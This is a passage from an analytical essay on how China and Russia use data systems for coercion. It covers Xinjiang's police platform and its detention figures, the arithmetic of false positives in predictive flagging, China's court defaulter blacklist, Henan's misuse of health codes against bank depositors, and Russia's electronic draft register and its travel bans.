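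The platform also restricted people who were not in detention. A week after his release from several weeks in a police cell, a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to keep away from public places. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer said that this was better than being at the police station. Nobody had told him about the restriction or how he might lift it. Excluding people from public places worked as coercion because the police were a few minutes away and the camps were open.

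### How much of it was AI

Accounts differ on how much the platform relied on artificial intelligence. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists that obtained internal documents about the system, describes AI selecting whole categories of residents for detention. James Mulvenon, an expert ICIJ consulted, thought the platform substituted AI for human judgement. But Human Rights Watch found from the app that much of the system seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. It remained unclear how far the central computer used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote.

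The risk scores that Kang describes would not have needed machine learning either. Administrators often scored people out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. If each deduction were, hypothetically, ten points, a bearded Uyghur man of 30 would lose 30 points for these traits alone.

Police phone searches were also mechanical. Human Rights Watch (2023) examined a leaked police database containing a list of about 50,000 forbidden files. An app that police forced Urumqi residents to install computed a short code from each file and compared it with the codes on the list. The app searched 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018 and found matches on about 1,400. More than half of the matched files were ordinary religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran. Only 4% of the flagged phones, about 56, held files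 calling for violence, though the true number may be higher because nearly half of the flagged phones contained files that Human Rights Watch could not identify.

Software like this very rarely mistakes one file for another. It flagged innocent people because officials had put the Quran on the list.

AI helped the police collect data. Some cameras could recognise faces, and the app collected descriptions of cars, presumably so that cameras could track them. Without such tools the police would have known much less about where people went. But on the available evidence, ordinary databases connected the records, officials wrote the rules for identifying suspects, and a very large workforce visited and arrested people.

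### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, which ICIJ published in November 2019, include four secret bulletins about the platform. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, the documents came through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, and several experts confirmed that they were authentic. China's embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news".

Bulletin No. 14 covers southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017 (dates quoted from the text by Catholic News Agency, 2019). That week, the platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown of what happened to them.

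| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not itemised | 419 | 1.7% |

Two thirds of the people on the list were detained, or 87% excluding the 5,508 whom officials could not detain. ICIJ reports that some of those 5,508 could not be found, that others had died while someone else kept using their identity cards, and that officials found some students and government employees "difficult to handle". The breakdown lists no one as cleared, so officers cleared at most the 419 people it leaves out.

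These figures cover one week in one part of Xinjiang, early in the mass detentions, and other weeks may have been quieter. The bulletin doesn't record how many of the people flagged had done anything violent. As a rough indication, the government reported in a March 2019 white paper that the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, fewer than the number of people the camps took in during these seven days.

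Officers cleared so few people because the instructions put the burden of proof on the suspect. Bulletin No. 20 concerned Zapya, an app for passing files directly between phones, which was popular where internet service was poor. The authorities had counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users in Xinjiang, roughly one Uyghur in six. They had identified 32 of these users as having joined terrorist organisations, or about one in 58,000. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs ‘One by One’ for Using a Mobile App* quotes the order that followed, which required officials to investigate users individually and put them into "concentrated training" if they could not "eliminate" the suspicion against them.

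### Ten threats in a million people

One user in 58,000 is a very low base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a system looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that low base rates set a limit on what AI can do for a dictator. In their example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99% accurate. Suppose this means that it is right about 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. Then

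threats found = 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10

innocent people flagged = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

The police receive about 10,010 names. About 10 of them, or one in a thousand, belong to real threats. The other 10,000 are false positives, people the system wrongly flags.

If the police require stronger evidence before the system flags anyone, it will miss some threats. A stricter setting might flag 1,000 innocent people and catch only six of ten threats, while a looser one might catch all ten but flag 50,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off between punishing the innocent and missing opponents the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

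The claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false positives alongside the ten threats, and the police could easily check twenty people. Even at 99% accuracy, adding a second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would cut the 10,000 false positives to about 100. But nobody knows how to build such a test for future disloyalty. Police who detain a man because he might become violent never find out whether he would have, so they have little data for training or checking the system.

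Human officers are supposed to provide a second check on the software's alerts, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this creates a bottleneck because alerts accumulate faster than people can review them. Letting the software decide alone, they say, magnifies its mistakes. They add that people under surveillance change their behaviour, so a model trained on earlier data becomes outdated. Officials also distort the data, hiding trouble when leaders want calm and inventing it when leaders want vigilance. The companies selling the software have reasons to exaggerate its reliability.

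### A state that could live with its errors

An official who had worked with Xinjiang's police data platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that every locality had quotas for arrests, so he and his colleagues began arresting people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. When the camps filled up, the government built more. He also said that officers faked checks when they were tired. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and close the case if he said yes, whether or not it was true. The data therefore included both arbitrary arrests and false alibis. This kind of shirking has always protected some of a ruler's targets, and it happened in Xinjiang even though the app was scoring the officers.

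Residents also adapted to the surveillance. Uyghurs on online message boards advised one another not to install Zapya, and many people abroad stopped phoning home. But the platform treated many forms of evasion as suspicious. The Aksu list includes people detained for repeatedly switching off their phones. A young woman living abroad, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, said an official rang her mother to ask how long she had had her phone number. Her mother was frightened and got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained both mother and son. Some adaptations, such as praying less or no longer talking to relatives overseas, were what the government wanted.

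Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that prediction forces a choice, but the choice limits a ruler only if he has a reason to avoid false positives. In Xinjiang, the government chose to detain innocent people. It had enough staff to act on the platform's lists and facilities to hold the people on them, and no independent court could order their release. The government later claimed success because Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. The lack of attacks doesn't show that the platform identified the right people, because detaining enough of a population would probably catch most would-be attackers by chance.

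The campaign required a lot of labour. If all 200,000 cadres were working at once, there was one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, not counting the police, which is close to the Stasi's ratio of one to 57. The Intercept (2021) found that Urumqi's police also relied on community informants. The Xinjiang Documentation Project holds a selection of the reports that state workers and residents submitted through another police app. It counts more than 400,000 from Urumqi alone between April 2017 and April 2019, or about 550 a day. The platform let the government pursue far more people in far more detail than it otherwise could have, but it did not reduce the number of people needed to do the work.

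### When errors frighten and when they enrage

In the deterrence rule from the first section, a person joins a protest if *b* > (*p* − *q*) × *c*, where *p* is the risk of punishment for people who protest and *q* is the risk for people who stay at home. False positives raise *q*. One million detainees out of 13 million people gives a *q* of about 8%. If open defiance in Xinjiang meant almost certain punishment, *p* was close to 100%. With a gain *b* of 5 and a punishment *c* of 100, as before, the right-hand side is 92 and nobody protests. ICIJ cites reports that police had orders to round up nearly 40% of the adults in some villages. Even there, the right-hand side would be about 60, so nobody would protest.

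If *q* stays at 8% but so many people protest at once that the police can punish only one protester in ten, the right-hand side falls to 2 and the same person joins. By this calculation, whether a government can still punish nearly everyone who openly resists matters more than how many innocent people it punishes.

Tursunay Ziavdun, who spent 11 months in a Xinjiang camp, recalled that neighbours greeted one another with surprise that they were still there. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the apparent randomness of detentions was useful to the state because people could not tell when they were safe. That uncertainty probably made people avoid many more kinds of behaviour than any written list of offences would have.

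Anastasopoulos and Lian's main Chinese example of errors causing a backlash is the covid health codes, which could confine people to their homes by mistake. Those errors affected people across the country, including the Han majority, and people could see that their neighbours had the same complaint. In Xinjiang the errors mainly affected minorities who make up a tiny share of China's population, and anyone who complained was likely to be detained. The two campaigns differed in many other ways, especially severity, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a government risks a backlash when its mistakes give many people the same grievance at once, and that its mistakes can frighten a small, isolated group for years without provoking one.

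In 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang, and the US Congress passed a law barring goods from the region on the presumption that they were made with forced labour. By October 2026 this response had largely lost momentum, according to ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026).

### Xinjiang in 2025 and 2026

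WBUR's *How China is breaking apart Uyghurs and their culture* (2026) reports that the government has closed most of the camps but kept a network of prisons and detention centres, and that the surveillance systems have grown. Human Rights Watch says official figures point to hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims still in prison. It also cites a May 2026 Financial Times analysis that found Xinjiang appears to have more prison capacity per person than anywhere else in the world.

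The best evidence on how the platform chooses people still comes from the leaks of 2017 to 2019, and recent accounts contain little about how it does so now. The model has probably spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 shows CETC building a system of the same name in Yinchuan, capital of the Ningxia region, for about $43 million. American companies supplied much of the early technology, but Kang found that their sales slowed sharply from 2019 and that Chinese firms have built on that technology.

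People still do much of the surveillance in Xinjiang. For Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2026), researchers interviewed 11 Uyghurs living in Australia, some of whom had recently visited Xinjiang. The visitors' relatives had needed official permission for the visits, and the visitors had to report what they did each day. Police interrogated one man more than a dozen times, once for over seven hours, and asked for the addresses and phone numbers of prominent Uyghurs.

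China's government rejects the accusations. It has described the camps as vocational training centres whose students kept their personal freedom, but the leaked manual for running them requires double-locked dormitory doors and measures to prevent escapes. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that abuses in Xinjiang "may constitute … crimes against humanity", and Beijing dismissed the report. The Xinjiang government told Kang's team in 2025 that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime, respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. It added that Western countries use the same technology and called the United States "a true surveillance state".

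Closing the camps did not free the people whom courts had sentenced. The Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) reports that the great majority of them received at least five years, that the average term is close to ten, and that there have been no mass pardons so far. Prisoners who began ten-year sentences in 2017 should start coming home in 2027. The camp manual told police to keep people released from the camps in sight for a year.

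## China's court blacklist and the red health codes in Henan

People anywhere in China can lose the right to buy a plane ticket for ignoring a court order to pay a debt, even if they have never attracted the attention of a police platform like Xinjiang's. Chinese agencies keep separate records and blacklists for different purposes, and the courts' list of people who ignore judgments is probably the most consequential for ordinary people. China has no national score for citizens, although foreign journalists have often treated the ticket ban as part of a "social credit system" that watches and scores everyone. *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (China Law & Policy, 2018) noted that the Western press had called the system "dystopian" and compared it to the television series *Black Mirror*.

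### Many records, no single score

*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, identifies four kinds of scheme called social credit. Government agencies keep blacklists of serious lawbreakers. A state-run register holds people's financial credit reports. Technology companies use algorithms to predict whether customers will repay loans. Some city governments also record residents' behaviour and reward or punish them for it. These city schemes come closest to the popular picture of social credit, but only 19 of about 330 cities had one.

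Of these schemes, the companies' scores depend most on prediction. Lenders eventually find out who defaulted and can correct their models, so repayment is much easier to predict than disloyalty, which the police in Xinjiang failed to predict.

Under what Chinese officials call joint punishment, one agency puts a person or company on a blacklist, and other agencies apply their own penalties without investigating the case again. Two documents from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, limit what agencies may do. The *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）* (2025) lists 13 kinds of record that agencies may use, including court judgments and professional qualifications, and forbids them to add others. The *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）* (2025) lists 14 kinds of punishment. Public bodies may bar people from an industry, a job, luxury spending or foreign travel, and may withhold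 subsidies and awards. Banks decide for themselves whether to lend less to someone with a bad record. GMT8 Press, in *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026), reported that new editions with the same number of categories replaced both documents in April 2026.

*关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), issued in March by the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and State Council, allows local governments to rate individuals only as a guide to giving rewards and bars private information from the ratings. Its warning against the spread and abuse of credit penalties suggests that some officials had gone too far. Local governments that break their own contracts are also to be recorded in the system and lose access to some public funds, which helps Beijing discipline its officials.

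These limits constrain local officials more than they do the national leadership. Some penalties on people who ignore judgments, such as the ban on founding a financial company, rest on a policy document from the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, rather than on a statute. The leadership could add more in the same way. Parliament had still not passed a general social credit law by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, which tracks the bill. The single rating that the government announced in April 2026 is for companies (Xinhua, *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation*, 2026).

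MERICS found in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2021) that police surveillance platforms were more invasive than social credit and had developed faster, with far fewer restrictions. Those platforms would be more useful to a government that wanted to find its opponents.

### From an unpaid judgment to a refused ticket

If a shopkeeper borrows 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) and doesn't repay it, the lender can sue. If the lender wins and the shopkeeper still doesn't pay, the lender can ask the court to enforce the judgment. The court then looks for the shopkeeper's assets and may freeze his account. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, reports that more than ten agencies help with these searches, including the police and the central bank.

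If the court decides that a debtor is refusing to pay, it can put him on the list of judgment defaulters, which the Supreme People's Court has published online since 2013. Anyone can then look up his name and part of his identity number. Airlines and railways check ticket buyers' identity numbers, so he can no longer fly or take a high-speed train, though he can still take a slow one. He can't buy luxury goods or serve as a company executive. State employers may not hire him, and he may not bid for government contracts. Banks will probably refuse him a loan, although the official list of punishments leaves that choice to them.

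A court official decides to list him, and software then matches his identity number whenever he tries to buy a ticket. Neither step needs AI. In the Supreme People's Court's annual report to parliament, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), the court's president, Zhang Jun, said that AI may only assist judges, who remain responsible for their rulings.

The shopkeeper can come off the list once he pays. If he travels for business and loses 3,000 yuan a month because he cannot fly, the ban will have cost him more than the debt after about 17 months. A pensioner who never flies would lose almost nothing, and someone with no money cannot pay, however much the ban hurts. The pressure should therefore work best on people who travel and are hiding money.

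Some of those people get around the ticket ban. Cao describes a debtor in Jiangsu province, surnamed Gu, who illegally bought plane and high-speed rail tickets and went abroad 25 times. Because his own account was frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to WeChat, an app widely used for payments in China, and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. The court eventually gave him a criminal sentence. Another debtor got his travel restrictions lifted temporarily by telling a court he needed medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble. In 2025, courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to obey judgments. Debtors who evade the ticket ban can face prison.

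### Does the list make people pay?

By 9 July 2019, Chinese courts had listed more than 14.5 million defaulters, and airlines and railways had refused to sell them about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). About a year earlier, China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) reported 11.22 million refused plane tickets. Refused plane tickets more than doubled between the two reports, while the number of listings rose by about 37%. The official refusal totals count tickets, not people, so a debtor who tried ten times could presumably add ten to the total.

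Court data reposted by Webull (2025) show 2.457 million new listings in 2024, 23.4% fewer than in 2023, and 2.821 million cases of "credit repair", the official term for clearing a bad record. *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势* (Xi, 2026), which draws on the court's own announcement, reports 2.34 million listings and 2.67 million repairs in 2025. Zhang Jun told parliament that the number of people on the list fell by 5.2% that year. Courts don't list every debtor they pursue. In the first half of 2025 they opened 5.312 million enforcement cases and made 1.033 million new listings, about one for every five cases, according to figures in *The number of new individuals included in the dishonesty list* (GMT8 Press, 2025).

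The court also claims that the penalties have so far pressured 18.85 million debtors into paying or otherwise complying, but its figure does not separate out those who would have complied without them. Suppose 30 of every 100 listed debtors pay, and 20 of those 30 would have paid anyway because the court had frozen their accounts. The list then caused ten payments, but a count like the court's would credit it with 30.

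The sums recovered also don't measure the ticket ban's effect. Courts collected 2.2 trillion yuan (about $316 billion) through enforcement in 2025, and China Daily's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt* (2019) reports 4.4 trillion yuan for the three years from March 2016. Courts also seize property and take money directly from accounts, so the ticket ban can account for only part of these sums.

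Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the court, told reporters that the shrinking list was a "positive signal" that enforcement and social credit were having an effect. But Zhang Jun said that courts no longer list debtors who really have no assets, and that they give a grace period to those who are willing and potentially able to pay. Either change would shorten the list even if nobody became more honest. The share of civil judgments that people obeyed without enforcement rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025, while courts were making fewer listings. This slightly weakens the idea that the list drives repayment, though courts may have been choosing their targets better.

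All these figures come from the Supreme People's Court, which runs the list. Zhu (2026) notes in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* that Xi Jinping and other senior Party leaders reviewed the report before Zhang delivered it. A convincing test would compare similar debtors in courts that adopted the grace periods early and late. If repayment fell where courts listed fewer people, the list would be responsible for some of the repayment credited to it.

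### Who ends up on the list

Neither Zhang's report nor the court's March 2026 announcement gives the number of wrongful listings. According to Xi, the court acknowledges a wider problem of irregular enforcement, which it says happens from time to time and is fairly serious in some places. The court blames heavy caseloads and says a three-year clean-up will cover 27 steps of the process.

The most common mistake has probably been blacklisting people who could not pay. In July 2025 the court published model cases to teach judges to distinguish debtors who refuse to pay from those who cannot, which suggests that judges had sometimes confused the two. *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* (2025), a blog post, discusses these cases. Blacklisting is worse for an insolvent person than for someone who can pay but refuses, because the usual way off the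 list is to pay.

In 2025 and 2026 the government made it easier to clear several kinds of bad record. *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (Caixin Global, 2025) describes the sequence of new rules. The largest change for bank customers was separate from the courts' blacklist. In *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025), the People's Bank of China ordered that its credit register stop showing overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan each from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them by 31 March 2026, with no application needed.

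The National Development and Reform Commission's *信用修复管理办法*, in force since 1 April 2026, gives people and companies a right to credit repair for agency blacklists and penalties. The website Credit China may display a serious offence for one to three years. After the minimum period, a company can apply for removal if it has put things right and publishes a promise that its documents are genuine. The commission's website should normally answer within ten working days and may not charge a fee. It generally no longer displays individuals' records. An applicant can object to a refusal, but the objection goes back to the agency that made the entry, and no independent body has to review it.

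Critics of the government can end up on the courts' list because a court can order them to apologise or pay damages for what they wrote. The investigative journalist Liu Hu told reporters that he lost a defamation case over accusations against an official, refused to pay an extra fee that the court demanded, and found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket. His case shows that critics can be blacklisted this way, but it is little evidence of how many activists, lawyers or journalists have been, and the official totals do not divide debtors by occupation. Anyone who wanted to use the list against a critic would first need a judgment, but that is a weak safeguard in China, where Zhang's report commits the courts to "the Party's absolute leadership".

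The state also has simpler ways to exclude its critics. Under the Lawyers Law, which the official list of punishments cites, anyone with a criminal conviction for an intentional offence may not practise law, so a lawyer convicted of subversion loses their career even if they owe no debt. Men who persist in refusing to enlist are barred from state jobs, a milder penalty than the automatic restrictions Russia attaches to its draft register. The list also lets agencies restrict a person's bank accounts and phone service. It reserves that penalty for telecoms fraud and for people who sell or lend their accounts, but technically it could be applied to anybody.

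### How depositors' codes turned red

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, stopped customers from withdrawing money online. Fortune (2022) reported that investigators had found that a shareholder in all four banks had colluded with bank staff to attract deposits illegally through internet platforms. Hundreds of depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their savings from the regulators.

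Many of them then found they could not move around the city. During the pandemic, every phone displayed a health code. A green code let the holder into public places, and a red one barred them from those places and from public transport. At each entrance, people scanned the venue's code and a guard checked the colour that came up. Red was supposed to mean a high risk of infection, but according to Fortune, no city in Henan, including Zhengzhou, had a covid risk area at the time.

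Party disciplinary inspectors opened an investigation on 17 June after depositors complained, as reported in *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* (Cao, 2022). They found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. According to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, 446 of them had scanned venue codes in Zhengzhou, while the other 871, about two thirds, were outside Henan and had scanned Zhengzhou codes that other people shared with them.

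The inspectors named two officials who made the decision, and China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives their posts. Feng Xianbin ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre and was also a deputy head of the Party commission that oversees the police and courts. Zhang Linlin was his deputy at the command centre and led the city's Communist Youth League. Feng and Zhang gave the job to two officials responsible for social stability and health codes and to a deputy manager of the city's big data company. These three arranged for the depositors' codes to turn red when scanned.

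So five people confined or turned away 1,317 others. Detaining the same people would have taken about 15,800 officer-hours, at the illustrative rate of 12 officer-hours per arrest. Guards who checked phones at stations and hotels helped the five unwittingly, because they saw only a colour and could not tell a bank customer's red code from that of somebody with covid.

Officials needed very little new technology to turn a disease-control tool against bank customers. The health code already tied a phone to a named person, and years of lockdowns had taught the public to obey the codes and the guards to enforce them. The officials added a reason for a red code that had nothing to do with infection. They chose the targets themselves, for which a spreadsheet of depositors' names would have been enough, and nothing in the inspectors' findings suggests that AI helped them choose. Software carried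 out their order automatically.

The red health codes were harder to pass off as a fault than a single declined card. Hundreds of customers of the same four banks saw their codes turn red at once, in a province without a covid risk area, and they were in touch with one another. The scandal became national news within days.

The Party removed Feng from his post and his Party position and demoted Zhang, as Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports. The other three received lesser punishments or warnings. The inspectors said that Feng and Zhang had acted "without authorization", which placed the blame on the city level. The depositors got no court ruling, and legal experts told Sixth Tone that the question of liability for invading their privacy remained unanswered.

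The journalist Feng (2022) reported on 8 July, in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, that some depositors' codes had turned red again only weeks after the officials lost their jobs. The city's hotline confirmed that it had received such reports. Someone may have given a new order, or nobody may have undone the old one. A depositor at a station had no way to find out which, and nobody there to appeal to.

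### Blank paper

Henan's depositors were a small group with an unusual grievance. Far more people had seen their health codes turn red, or been locked into a building, on health grounds that seemed arbitrary to them. They often got no clear explanation or workable appeal, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, and by late 2022 this had gone on for nearly three years.

In October 2022, banners attacking the lockdowns and the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had kept residents from escaping. Crowds gathered in several cities over the following days. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to delete or police to cite. Some called for political change as well as an end to lockdowns.

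On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of controls since the start of the pandemic. Officials who had spoken of a "people's war" against the virus now stressed that it had weakened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern threshold whiplash, in which the authorities tighten a control until it causes a backlash and then loosen it abruptly. They also mention the economic and administrative strain of the lockdowns. The timing suggests that the protests hurried the decision, but the policy might have ended without them.

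Dropping the controls also ended most of the daily scanning that had made the red code effective. A code can keep people out of shops and stations only while every shop and station checks it. People use China's payment apps and identity-card checks for their own convenience, however, and are unlikely to protest to have them abolished.

The relaxation did not extend to the protesters. Police detained some of them and pressured others, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, and the authorities suppressed public discussion and commemoration of the protests. After the crowds had gone home, police could pursue protesters individually. Some protesters in Beijing said that officers had phoned them because their mobiles had been recorded near the site. This method requires a phone company's location records and an officer to make the call.

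## Russia's draft register and Moscow's facial recognition

Officials in Zhengzhou had to misuse a disease-control tool to keep bank customers off the streets, but Russia's parliament wrote a comparable power into law. A Russian man who ignores a call-up notice can now, without court approval, lose the right to leave the country, drive a car or register a flat.

Russia drafts men aged 18 to 30 for a year's military service. Officially, conscripts do not fight in Ukraine, but many come under pressure in the barracks to sign contracts that send them there. Mobilisation, which President Vladimir Putin ordered in 2022, is a separate procedure that sends reservists to the war.

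The old draft relied on paper summonses delivered by hand, and many men avoided them by living away from their registered address. Moscow's chief enlistment officer, Maxim Loktev, called this the main reason conscripts failed to appear, according to Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023). Parliament responded with a bill creating an electronic register. Kozlov's *‘As Quietly as Possible’* (2023) reports that parliament spent 23 minutes on the bill's second and third readings, and that several members complained they had seen the 55-page text only an hour before the session. Putin signed the law on 14 April 2023.

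### From a notice to a driving ban

The register combines data that other agencies already hold on a man. The Interior Ministry and the tax service supply some of it, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law on electronic summonses and restrictions on ‘dodgers’* (2023). The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025) lists his address, job, education, tax filings, pension records, medical data and court history among the data.

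Men can no longer avoid being served a summons by refusing to open the door or the message. An electronic summons counts as served once it reaches the recipient's account on the government services portal, Gosuslugi. TASS, the state news agency, adds that a summons that could not be delivered, on paper or electronically, counts as served seven days after the enlistment office enters it in the register.

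Under the 2023 text of Russia's law on military duty, the ban on leaving Russia begins on the day the summons counts as served. The EU asylum agency's *Delivery of conscription summonses* describes it as beginning earlier, on the day the summons enters the register. On either reading, a man loses the right to leave the country before he has had a chance to disobey the summons.

If an enlistment office enters a summons on 1 March telling a man to appear on 20 March, the summons counts as served by 8 March and he is barred from going abroad. Within a day the register sends him a warning. If he hasn't appeared by 9 April, 20 days after the appointed date, the register issues a second decision, which can impose six further restrictions.

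| Restriction | Who has to enforce it | In the first reported package |
|---|---|---|
| No registering as a sole trader | Tax service | Yes |
| No registering as self-employed | Tax service | Yes |
| No registering property or rights to it | Property registry | Yes |
| No driving | Traffic police | Yes |
| No registering a vehicle | Traffic police | Yes |
| No loans | Banks and other lenders | No |

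The register generates each decision automatically, and the local military commissar signs it electronically. Regional governments may also withhold benefits and other payments. Several of the bans block only new registrations, so a man who already works as a sole trader can apparently keep doing so.

The law calls these restrictions "temporary measures" to make people appear. The commissar must lift them within a day of the man reporting or proving that he had a good reason to stay away, such as illness or a relative's funeral. The man can also appeal. But a Russian who reports to the enlistment office to recover his right to drive may be drafted while he is there, whereas a debtor on China's court blacklist can get off it by paying the debt.

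### A slow start

The register took two years to start working and longer to have much effect. Aksyutina (2024), in *Russia launches electronic summons registry in test mode*, reported a trial in the regions of Ryazan, Sakhalin and Mari El in September 2024. Full operation began in May 2025. The New Times reported at the time that Idite Lesom, a group that helps men avoid military service, had not yet heard from anyone who had received a summons through the site.

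The first report of a man stopped at an airport because of the draft register came in September 2025. The Movement of Conscientious Objectors doubted it because the man's papers did not show which enlistment office had imposed the travel ban. By the end of October, the movement's lawyer, Artyom Klyga, had recorded electronic summonses in 20 regions. He told the EUAA that month that the travel ban was the only restriction the authorities had begun to apply.

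That changed with a conscript from Kaliningrad, who ignored an electronic summons in November 2025 to "clarify" his data. Twenty days after the date on the summons, the register imposed five of the six restrictions on him, Meduza's Russian edition reported in March 2026. News.ru, citing a Telegram channel, described similar notices in Chelyabinsk, Krasnodar, Krasnoyarsk and Kuzbass. That month Vladimir Tsimlyansky, a senior General Staff officer, confirmed to reporters that the draft was using the register and electronic summonses for the first time, according to the newspaper Vedomosti.

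The restriction on loans was missing. Campaigners said the link between the register and private banks was not yet working. The wording of the law may be part of the reason, since it requires the register to send each decision to the tax, property and interior authorities but does not list any bank as a recipient. The campaigners also warned that an entry in the register did not mean the traffic police or the property registry would act on it.

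### Stopped at passport control

Border guards were connected to the register early, and complaints from men they turned back grew from March 2026. Charter97, a Belarusian opposition news site, published the best count available. Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia contacted the campaign group Idite Lesom. Of these, 50 got out and 23 did not. This 32% refusal rate is a poor guide to how often the travel ban works, because some of the 50 had no ban against them, and men who are stuck have more reason to ask campaigners for help.

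One man who had lived in Indonesia for several years came home to Russia for two weeks and could not go back. Another checked the register before a flight to Yerevan and found no travel ban, then learned of one from the border guard and saw it appear in the register a few minutes later. A man from Novosibirsk persuaded his enlistment office to lift his ban, but two days later the border guards' system still showed it and they refused him again. It is unclear whether a passport check can trigger a ban or whether existing bans are slow to appear on the public website.

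In September, guards stopped a 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region who had finished his service in 2024. He is the first reservist known to have been stopped on an enlistment office's orders. According to UNN's *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country*, he had obeyed a summons in November 2025, and officials had pasted a mobilisation order into his papers during the visit. The register still recorded that he had failed to appear. The Ukrainian magazine Focus reported that guards in Krasnodar took him aside and, about an hour later, handed him the ban on leaving the country. Campaigners cautioned that one case does not establish a rule for all reservists.

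Some men still leave Russia despite these controls. One crossed the land border into Kazakhstan although the register showed a travel ban and other restrictions against him. Belarus was a popular way out until April 2026, when guards at Minsk airport stopped a Russian flying to Georgia and Armenia. The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026) quotes a Belarusian border spokesperson as saying that Russia and Belarus share a "common database". The route did not close completely. Four of the 11 men who told Idite Lesom they had tried it got through.

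### Then a fine, now a set of bans

In 2022, a man who ignored a mobilisation summons faced a maximum fine of 3,000 roubles, roughly €30. The authorities raised the maximum to 30,000 roubles in October 2023. Ignoring a summons was not a crime in 2022 and still isn't, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as nonsense* (2026). The article of the law that created the restrictions does not mention mobilisation, but Meduza concludes from the register's technical specification that the state intends to use the restrictions for mobilisation.

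The new penalties hurt some men much more than others. A delivery driver who earns, say, 80,000 roubles a month and stops driving loses more than 26 times the 2022 fine in the first month, while a student with no car, no flat and no plans to borrow loses almost nothing. A driving ban also would not persuade a man who thinks reporting for duty could kill him. Kyiv Post, carrying interviews by the news agency AFP, quotes Klyga as saying that conscripts are ending up in the war "in record numbers" and can reach the front within a month of signing a contract. The six restrictions probably work best on men who have merely put off reporting.

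The travel ban keeps a man in a country where the police can still come for him, so it can work even if he isn't persuaded to comply. It does more than any other measure in the 2023 law to close the main escape route of 2022, when Russians could avoid mobilisation by leaving.

It is not known whether restricted men then report. The authorities do not appear to have published how many men the register has restricted or how many of them later reported. Russia called up about 295,000 men in 2025, but the Defence Ministry sets its targets in advance (135,000 for that autumn), so meeting them is little evidence of the register's effect. Officials could learn more by comparing attendance in the 20 regions that had electronic summonses in October 2025 with attendance elsewhere, but if they have done so, they have not published the results.

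This kind of pressure worked on at least one man. A Moscow DJ told AFP that he had tried to avoid service but could not get a driving licence or a foreign passport without the right military papers, so he gave in and spent a year in an army medical unit. Ordinary paperwork stopped him, rather than the register's bans, and his case cannot show how many others kept avoiding service.

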